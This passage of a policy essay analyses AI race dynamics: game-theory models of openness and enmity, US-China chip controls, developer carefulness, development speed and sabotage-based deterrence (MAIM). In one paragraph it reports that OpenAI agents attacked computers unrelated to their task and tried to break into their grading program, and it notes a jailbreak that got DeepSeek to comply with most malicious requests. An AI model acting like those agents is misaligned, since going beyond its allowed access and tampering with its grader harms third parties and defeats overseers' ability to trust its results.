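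When luck matters a lot, openness is safer overall. Even equally matched rivals then gain little from cutting safety, and openness stops a weak state from taking large risks in the hope that its rival is weak too. When the race is decisive, the harm openness does in close races outweighs this benefit.

In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous condition once decisiveness, m, passes 6. At that value, a rival with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so the outcome still depends a great deal on luck. Their summary, that openness is less risky except when decisiveness is high, is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

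But the example also assumes near-total hostility. By the formula for level rivals, two developers that can see each other's capabilities take full precautions as long as m is no more than 2/e. This limit is about 2 when e is 0.9, and 20 when e is 0.1. Calm therefore makes openness safer: governments on good terms can reveal that they are level in a fairly decisive race and still take full precautions, while bitter rivals might do better to hide their capabilities from each other.

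States would be at least as safe if they didn't even know their own capabilities. This is of little use as an AI policy, because developers constantly test their own models.

Both effects of openness assume that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's systems can also cause a disaster, both sides take less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are also private, weak states become more careful unless enmity is extreme, because their own precautions still protect them if they lose. The most reckless states are then moderately strong ones, which is a further problem because they are more likely to win than weak ones.

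In the simulations, a decisive race in which both sides' precautions matter about equally can be close to its most dangerous even when enmity is low. A modest improvement in relations would then reduce the danger only slightly, and only very low enmity would make the race safe.

### What rivals need to know about each other

The models of Stafford and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues leave out agreements between rivals. When rivals can agree to slow down, openness also lets each side check whether the other is keeping its word.

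Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to their model of two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop. A company's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys, after a fixed lag. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as capability can. If one company races in secret for six months while the other keeps pace with safety research, the secret racer gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. Its rival can race in response, but only after that lead exists.

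When disaster is unlikely enough, the two companies race no matter how open they are. When it is likely enough, they can hold back however long the lag. In between, they can both hold back only if the lag is short. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think that companies could gain from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

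Openness can still fail to end a race when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two companies that can each stop for good. News of a stop takes time to arrive, and each company suspects that the other might never stop. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow. But it also reduces what a company loses by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both companies wait for the other, neither stops.

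In the worked example, speeding up the news first destroys an agreement to stop and later makes stopping possible again. This happens only when each company thinks there is roughly a 7% to 12% chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. With more trust, faster news doesn't destroy the agreement. If they put the chance below about 5%, both companies race until disaster strikes, however fast the news travels. The exact percentages depend on the example's other values, but the example shows that faster news can't make up for a complete lack of trust.

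Calm probably helps when rivals can make agreements, because a government that doesn't see its rival as an enemy is more likely to believe the rival's promise to stop. This can help even if defeat would be just as bad as before. In the models without agreements, calm works only by making defeat less frightening.

Testing a rival's models and inspecting its data centres can't establish what it would do with advanced AI once it had won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may gain a decisive advantage over another and wants to show that it wouldn't use it to violate the other's sovereignty. Only the first state knows whether it would keep to this. If the second state doesn't believe it, enmity can stay high even when both sides know exactly how capable the other's systems are.

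## Does it matter who develops advanced AI first?

A government may have good reason to fear losing an AI race. Developers differ in how carefully they build AI systems, and governments differ in how they treat people who can't resist them. People who say a particular country or company must win often treat these two differences as one.

If a careful developer comes first, a disaster that harms everyone is less likely, so even its rivals have a reason to welcome that. It also matters what the winner does with its system, because a system that works exactly as intended can still help a dictator control a whole population. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit.

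In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers take less care when there is more enmity between them. A democracy that fears a dictatorship's AI will therefore take more risks, even if its fear is justified. It could end up no more careful than the dictatorship, which would remove one of the two reasons for wanting it to win.

How much each reason matters depends on how hard advanced AI is to control. If the winner can't control what it has built, its intentions make little difference. If control turns out to be easy, almost any developer will avoid disaster, and the winner's intentions matter a great deal. So people often disagree about whether their side should race because they disagree about the chance of losing control.

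### The case for getting ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it complete dominance over those without it, and he thought China was still in contention. He also argued that getting ahead would make the technology safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his claim that a front-runner with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by doing extra work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, but one or two months would not. He argued that Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

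Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a similar argument since at least early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, that he was still concerned about racing. He worried most about an evenly matched race between the United States and China. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, a Spanish report on the interview, he wanted to keep a two-year lead by restricting chip exports and to use part of it for safeguards. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic set the target at 12 to 24 months. It predicted that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will be reluctant to regulate them.

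By September 2026 Amodei was calling for slower development, but he still wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures for keeping China behind: limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. His follow-up essay, discussed in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

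The American government has adopted this argument's goal of staying ahead but has shown much less interest in using its lead to improve safety. Its 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and promised to remove regulatory barriers. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying it could let China overtake the United States (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. A government that believes this will be reluctant to give up even a month of its lead for testing.

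The US government's actions have been less consistent than its speeches. It has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the race decided everything.

### How large is the lead?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers were six or seven months behind American ones. Other measures give smaller gaps, and by some of them the best Chinese models are just as capable. ChinaTalk also estimated that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow the Americans so closely. They do this by distilling American models, adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work, and training on the same specialised data at a lower price.

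Amodei wants a year or two for safety work, and a lead of six or seven months is too short for that if Chinese developers keep up their present speed. But they might not be able to. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so losing a large share of that power sets a company back less than one might expect, and China is also short of chips.

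If this is right, the United States could be much more careful without falling behind, even with no agreement with China. But a company that spent those six months using its best system internally to build the next one could extend its lead without making its systems any safer.

The American advantage in chips is much larger than the advantage in models. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda*, from September 2025, attributes part of the shortage to a special kind of memory that advanced AI chips need and China struggles to make. Analysts expected China's main supplier to produce enough of it in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's existing chips. Huawei was then promising a single cluster with more than 520,000 newer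 ones.

Chinese developers have found ways around the controls. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the export rules did not cover when Anthropic published its paper in May 2026. Anthropic thinks closing these routes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of one to two years, and that China would have caught up already without the controls. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict, but Chinese executives have also named the shortage of chips as their main constraint.

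The controls probably lengthen the American lead, though nobody can observe how long it would be without them. They also provoke hostility. After Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and confrontation, and the state-run *Global Times* called his proposals a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a hostile laggard that is still close enough to win may gamble on a system it doesn't understand, and China looks close to that position in late 2026.

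The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies another race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, to Amodei's proposal. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to take advantage. The laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. The article notes that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing.

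### When is it worth racing?

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument for racing requires. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if a careful developer builds advanced AI first and 40% if a careless one does. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 25%.

If the careful developer races, its chance of coming first rises from 50% to 70%, but the hurry adds ten percentage points to both developers' risks. The total risk is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%, or 29%, which is higher than if it hadn't raced. Racing would reduce the total risk only if it raised the careful developer's chance of winning above about 83%.

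Racing can reduce the total risk if the developers differ more in how careful they are. If the careless developer's risk were 80%, the same race would reduce the total risk from 45% to 41%. With the other numbers unchanged, racing lowers the total risk when the careless developer's risk is above 60%. Racing is therefore justified on safety grounds only if it has a very large effect on who wins or the rival is very reckless.

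So far the example counts only disasters, but a government also cares about how the winner would use its system. Suppose it values outcomes as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues: 1 if the careful developer's system works, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if the rival's system works, where e is the government's enmity toward the rival. Suppose also that the developers' chances of winning return to 50% each if both race, and that the careful one's chance falls to 30% if only the careless one races. Whenever anyone races, the risk of disaster is 20% if the careful developer wins and 50% if the careless one does.

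| Who races | Chance that the careful developer is first | Risk of disaster | Value to the careful side, e = 0.1 | Value to the careful side, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 25% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Only the careful developer | 70% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Both | 50% | 35% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Only the careless developer | 30% | 41% | 0.56 | 0.42 |

When enmity is 0.5, the careful side does better by racing whether or not its rival races, even though it would prefer that neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When enmity is 0.1, the careful side races only if it expects its rival to race. This is a trust dilemma, in which reassurance can prevent the race. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when enmity falls below about 0.27.

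Calmer international relations could make a race to develop advanced AI slightly less reckless, and might also remove the reason to start one. But even a calm government would race if it were convinced its rival was racing, so it also needs a way to find out what the rival is doing.

### Why the winner might lose too

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most direct argument against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept nearly everything that supporters of racing believe, including that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage is what makes a race so dangerous, because a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be the worst one to lose control of.

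They add that an advantage can be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast near the end, since otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. Improvement that fast leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones may not work on much stronger systems. On this argument, the larger the advantage, the less likely the winner is to be able to benefit from it. Rivals who saw such a project coming might also attack it.

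Even if developers could control the system, that wouldn't determine how people used it. A company, project leader or security agency with a decisive advantage over China would have the same advantage over other Americans, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei said democracies should never use AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his concern that too few people might control the technology. But enforcing such limits requires courts, legislators and journalists who know what a project is doing, and a government in a hurry has reasons to keep that secret from them.

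Katzke and Futerman also show how fear of a rival can make an extreme risk seem worth taking. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control and killing everyone. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it thought Chinese dominance was less than half as bad as extinction, and expected China to keep control of its system, waiting would be the better choice at the same probabilities.

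They conclude that these dangers put well-informed governments in a trust dilemma, and that inspections could then prevent a race. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on what governments believe. A president who considers the danger a hoax, as Trump called it in September 2026, sees only the benefits of winning and will want to race even if he is certain China isn't racing. In that case, evidence about the risks might do more good than inspections.

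In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a safe lead is obtainable. An AI system may let its owner dominate rivals with far weaker systems but give no decisive advantage over rivals only slightly behind. A large lead is hard to keep because rivals can copy proven methods or steal the finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, too low to keep out a well-resourced government. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the Americans would still control it.

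To illustrate their argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because it is doubtful that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Racing is then no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races, so on these numbers a government never does worse by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact values. Their case depends more on the claim that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, and that a country that holds back can still use agreements and deterrence to restrain its rival.

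### Paying for safety in advance

A developer that races to gain a lead gives up safety work to do so, which weakens the case for using the lead to work on safety later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a developer moving twice as fast has half as long to study each generation of models. If it moves at double speed for two years while its rival keeps to the old pace, it gains a two-year lead. It can then pause for two years to work on safety while the rival catches up. After four years, both developers are where they would have been without the race, and the first has gained no extra time for safety work.

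It has moved its safety work from earlier models to later ones. That could still be a good exchange. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks today's models can teach researchers much more. If he is right, two years of work on advanced systems might be more useful than two years of work on weaker ones.

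For a developer to gain time for safety work by sprinting ahead, it has to stop before its systems become too dangerous to study, even though its investors, its generals and perhaps its president will be telling it that it is winning. Its rival also has to keep to its old pace during the sprint. If the rival speeds up as well, neither gains a lead, and both lose time for safety.

Some of the work also can't wait for better models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five kinds of catastrophe, and alignment would prevent only one of them, a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a war to stop a rival getting it, a series of shocks that breaks society down, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Laws and treaties against these take time to negotiate, and AI systems that speed up technical research may not speed up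 the negotiations.

### Is China racing?

Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear set on reaching superintelligence first. At least in public, it doesn't talk or act as though that were its aim, and China and the United States haven't imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They draw on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that Americans and groups associated with the United States had created almost all of the narrative that China is racing for superintelligence. Technology companies lobby on the subject, and industries with inside knowledge have in the past exaggerated foreign threats when it suited them.

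Anthropic replies that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips and is determined to lead. Both descriptions can be true, because a government may want a profitable AI industry and a modern army without trying to reach superintelligence first, and it can pursue them without abandoning safety work. Even Anthropic warns in its policy paper that calling the competition a "race" can mislead, because it expects no finish line.

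Still, the evidence that China isn't racing may not last. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took the many freely downloadable models as a sign that no real race was under way. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. They could have commercial reasons for this. But Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one, and by late 2026 American leaders had talked of a race a great deal.

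Their alternative is to make every developer safer, including the rival. No country benefits if another loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example with invented numbers, methods that cut the careless developer's risk from 40% to 30% would reduce the total risk from 25% to 20% without anyone racing. Risk compensation could cancel some of that gain.

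### Which developers are more careful?

Anyone who wants a particular developer to win for the sake of safety has to show that it is more careful than the others. The evidence shows a difference between the United States and China in protection against misuse. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reports five out of ten for a different set of companies. An American government testing centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

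That gap is very large, although the Americans who measured and publicised it are hardly neutral. Chinese developers also release many models for anyone to download, which lets users remove any safeguards. But training a model to refuse to help criminals is a different skill from keeping it under human control, and a developer could be good at one and poor at the other.

American developers haven't reliably kept their systems under control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may have more of these incidents on record partly because they have the strongest models and disclose more about them.

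So the evidence gives a reason to prefer an American winner if the main worry is misuse by criminals or terrorists. That reason is much weaker if the main worry is loss of control. In that case, which company wins may matter more than which country, because the winner could be the least careful American developer.

Supporting the most careful company works only if it stays careful while it wins. Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed and to get companies to compete on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has boasted of a possible market of $30 trillion. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. A company's past caution is some evidence of how it will act in the future, but it had less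 to lose by slowing down then.

### Companies, states and joint projects

Companies answer to governments and courts, at least in principle. A regulator can demand tests or stop a release, and independent evaluators can work inside a company, as Anthropic has promised to allow. But companies also answer to investors, and their security is too weak to protect a long lead from foreign spies.

A government project could have much better security, and it wouldn't need to sell anything. Calmer relations between governments should also affect its safety decisions more directly than a company's. But the government would be overseeing itself, probably in secret. Katzke and Futerman point out that strict secrecy and surveillance could deter talented researchers, and that putting everything in one place makes the project easier to destroy. They expect very few people to control the finished system.

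A joint project between rival powers would remove much of the reason to race, because every member would share in the result. Proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research resemble the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and Rendall and colleagues expect them to meet some of the same obstacles. Governments would have to agree on who controls the project, and each would worry that another was running a secret project at home. Rivals that trusted each other enough to overcome these obstacles might not need a joint project to prevent a race.

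Joint research limited to safety requires much less trust than more ambitious plans, because each government could keep its own developers and secrets. Rendall and his co-authors think it might succeed even if those plans fail. As a first step, they suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

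## What do peace, war and the threat of sabotage do to the pace of development?

Governments on good terms might share safety research, but they would probably also sell each other more chips, invest in each other's companies and let scientists move freely. This would help developers build advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it or to write laws for it. The world could therefore be less prepared for advanced AI even if calmer relations made individual developers more careful.

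### How calm could speed up AI

The supply of AI chips depends on several countries staying at peace. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) write in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that most advanced chips come from American companies such as Nvidia, which work with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Peace protects this supply chain and could also give Chinese developers access to it. They are short of chips partly because of American export controls.

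Investors are more willing to pay for data centres when they don't expect sanctions or missile strikes. American developers also rely on Chinese researchers, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and a more hostile government might keep those researchers away from sensitive work.

But hostility brings money too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a government programme to build advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. AI also advanced very quickly between 2022 and 2026, while relations between the two countries worsened and the United States restricted chip sales. Hostility short of war doesn't stop AI from advancing, though it might have advanced faster in a calmer world.

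Calm would probably speed up Chinese developers most, since the controls hold them back, and so narrow the American lead.

### The argument for slower growth

Long before the chip controls, Yudkowsky (2013) asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether humanity would be safer if the economy grew more slowly. (FAI, or friendly AI, is AI whose goals are good for people.) He thought safety required a long chain of insights, each building on the last, so extra researchers would help only a little. The work of building a powerful but unsafe system seemed easier to divide among many people, and more computing power would help it more than it would help safety. If so, growth speeds up the dangerous work more than the safety work. He would have preferred the world to have until 2055, rather than 2035, to work on safety. He didn't suggest slowing growth on purpose,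 but he wondered whether a good person should avoid chances to speed it up.

Wei Dai, a commenter, illustrated the problem with invented numbers. In this example, unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000. Each year the world does 10 units of work on unsafe AI and 1 on safe AI. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, unsafe AI arrives in about 35 years.

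In both cases, the world has done 100 units of safety work by then, because both kinds of work speed up equally. But the faster case leaves 65 fewer years in which people might notice the problem and move researchers into safety work. Yudkowsky added that the movement most likely to cause that shift was growing faster than the economy, which made extra years more valuable.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply by Katja Grace, argues that growth should instead help work that is hard to divide. If the population stays the same, growth lets each person do more in a lifetime, so one researcher can work through a chain of insights that several would otherwise have to pass on to each other. The argument is convincing when growth saves researchers time, but less so when growth leads more companies to hire more people to build AI.

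The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's argument needed five separate claims to be true, and he gave none of them more than a 50% chance. He also thought that growth speeds up the things people are trying to do more than it speeds up wars, so a faster-growing world would have fewer wars before it reached advanced AI. He argued that this matters for safety because people trying to win a war will choose to run less safe AI. Yudkowsky replied that almost any event looks improbable if someone breaks it into enough steps, and that faster growth would still leave less time for deep theory before the important decisions.

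*Existential Risk and Growth*, a later paper by Aschenbrenner, uses an economic model to show that faster growth could raise the danger for a while and still improve humanity's long-run chances, because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Even a short stagnation could do great harm by keeping the world in its most dangerous stage for longer. But the model describes a society choosing how much safety it wants, and a developer racing a rival may spend far less on safety than its society would like.

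Economic growth is a poor proxy for international calm, so none of this settles what calm would do. One commenter pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but greatly speed up research with military uses. Safety work has also changed since 2013. Much of it now needs computing power, as OpenAI found when it had to monitor its own models, so a richer developer can do more of it.

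### Slower progress and safer progress

How long a developer takes and how much safety work it does are separate questions. Suppose a system needs 100 units of development work, and the developer spends a share s of its resources on safety throughout. By the time the system is ready, the developer has done

100 × s/(1 − s)

units of safety work. Its yearly resources don't appear in the formula, because a poorer developer does less safety work each year but continues for more years. The numbers in this table are invented.

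| Conditions | Resources per year | Share spent on safety | Years until ready | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense peace | 50 | 10% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Calm, larger safety share | 100 | 20% | 1.25 | 25 |
| Calm, same safety share | 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 11 |
| War, with few chips | 25 | 5% | 4.2 | 5 |

In this example, war nearly doubles the time until the system is ready and halves the safety work. Calm shortens that time, and it more than doubles the safety work if the developer also spends a larger share on safety. If that share doesn't rise, the system is ready a year sooner with no more safety work done.

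However, some preparations take a fixed amount of time, however much money is spent. A legislature may need two years to pass a law, and researchers can't always speed up a series of insights. If the preparations take two years, they finish before the system is ready in the tense peace, but in the calm world with the larger safety share, the system is ready nine months before they finish.

The calm developer would then have to hold its system back for nine months. It might be willing to, since low enmity leads states to wait in Stafford and colleagues' model. To answer the objection about speed, calm therefore has to change when developers deploy as well as increase their safety budgets.

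### What war would do

A war involving Taiwan could greatly slow AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so developers could still train and run models, but they would struggle to build larger clusters. They would also keep finding ways to use their existing chips more efficiently. Progress might therefore jump when supplies returned.

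War would also change who pays for AI and what they want from it. Armies have been slow to adopt AI because of purchasing rules and a preference for human control, but a government that thought AI could win the war might provide emergency funding, put the work under military secrecy and exempt it from safety rules. Brundage expects competition with other states to make extra caution intolerable even in peacetime, and war would add to that pressure. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought companies might be satisfied with AI that worked as a tool, but a nation at war was less likely to be.

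Even the fear of losing ground could lead states to use AI dangerously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that weaker states might automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system did to some extent.

AI built in wartime could easily arrive later and be more dangerous. A brief blockade followed by years of hostility would be especially bad, because the delay would be short while the secrecy and emergency spending could last. A war that destroyed the main chip factories might delay advanced AI for much longer, perhaps long enough for safety research to catch up. But such a war could be a catastrophe, and the survivors would restart development with strong reasons to distrust each other.

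### Is a long wait more dangerous than a fast race?

The 2025 volume by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contains two opposing views on speed. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which everyone knows that advanced AI is coming but nobody knows how close anyone else is. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the danger comes from unrestrained competition.

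Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. When states can't tell whether a rival's new technology is for defence or attack, they assume the worst, and striking early can look sensible. She compares the present to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles, so a similar period could be worse.

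A faster transition would shorten this period. Kreps also expects advanced AI to help governments avoid misunderstandings, for example by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Governments and companies could run their own simulations but agree on common methods for testing them. Even partial agreement about the likely results of a military move could make a crisis easier to manage.

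Her argument depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She acknowledges that an open state may lose out to a closed one, and that China might prefer secrecy.

Brundage argues that speed makes crises more likely. In what he calls a flash war, automated military systems could react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before any leader understands it. A state could also attack a rival to stop it from completing an AI system that might disable the attacker's nuclear weapons. The Cold War superpowers had years to work out ideas about deterrence and set up ways of talking to each other, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks. Brundage also expects developers to cut corners unless governments agree on safety standards and verify that everyone follows them.

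Brundage is more convincing than Kreps about developers. Kreps's argument is mainly about preventing war between states, and it gives little reason to expect a developer in a hurry to test its systems more thoroughly. Fast progress also doesn't guarantee that rivals know each other's capabilities, and it makes a secret six-month lead a larger advantage. The volume's editors ask whether competition makes openness less likely. If it does, a fast race could remove the openness that Kreps's argument relies on.

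She also assumed that advanced AI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress up to December 2026 fits his forecast much better. A decades-long period of ambiguity now seems unlikely even if no one deliberately speeds up development.

Still, Kreps identifies a real problem with slowing down, because a pause that governments can't observe would prolong the ambiguity she fears.

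### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep the peace and restrain development through the threat of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If a state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this would discourage states from trying.

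Rivals must first be able to detect a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja think they currently can, because the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most companies is also weak enough for foreign spies to learn what the companies are doing.

States also need some idea of what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. This could quickly produce a huge lead or a loss of control.

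The threat also has to be credible, and the response has to stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues describe actions that escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. If governments discuss these steps beforehand, a rival is less likely to mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the energy supplies needed for training among the possible targets.

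### Would the threat work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that there is a red line in AI development as clear as a nuclear launch. A developer could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a definite activity. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI, so the early stages of a recursion may have begun. It might not be obvious to outsiders when AI goes from doing most of the research to doing all of it.

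Even a clear red line is useless if there is no time to react after a rival crosses it. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by penalizing it, which requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible response. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argues that a recursion might be over in days or weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that rivals could agree on earlier red lines once they could monitor each other better.

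They also say that red lines needn't be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. But Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy as evidence against MAIM, arguing that China would risk nuclear war by attacking an American AI project. If vague nuclear threats deter cyberattacks, they should also deter some of the attacks that MAIM depends on.

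Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a state threatened with sabotage may as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails, since giving up the project would mean losing it anyway.

Suppose success is worth V to a state, sabotage works with probability q, and successful sabotage also causes a loss c from wasted money and wider fighting. Going ahead is then worth (1 − q)V − qc more than stopping, so the state stops only if c is greater than V(1 − q)/q. That threshold is a ninth of V if sabotage works 90% of the time, and all of V if it works half the time. Covert sabotage that only spoils a training run might not cause enough loss to make the state stop, while an attack that does could start a war.

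Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push developers towards safer ones, and money spent protecting data centres couldn't go into making AI more capable. They also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because sabotage would come before a project succeeded instead of in retaliation for an attack. Sabotage could therefore discourage a project even if nobody could prove who carried it out.

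They compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison makes limited sabotage look less reliable, since covert attacks on Iranian facilities didn't stop the programme and the United States bombed nuclear sites there in June 2025.

AI could lead to preventive attacks even if no government adopted MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, or another country with a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's systems. Elsewhere in the RAND volume, James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because the rival can use decoys and other countermeasures. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its deterrent could still attack.

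Mueller groups the ways to avert such attacks into protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and making peace more attractive through openness or shared technology. The third depends on cooperation, which is easier when international relations are calm.

### Slow down, hide or hurry

A developer that expects sabotage is most likely to slow down if it can't protect itself but knows which activities its rivals will tolerate. It might, for example, keep people in charge of AI research to avoid provoking an attack. This would make the work slower but safer, because people would have more chances to notice mistakes.

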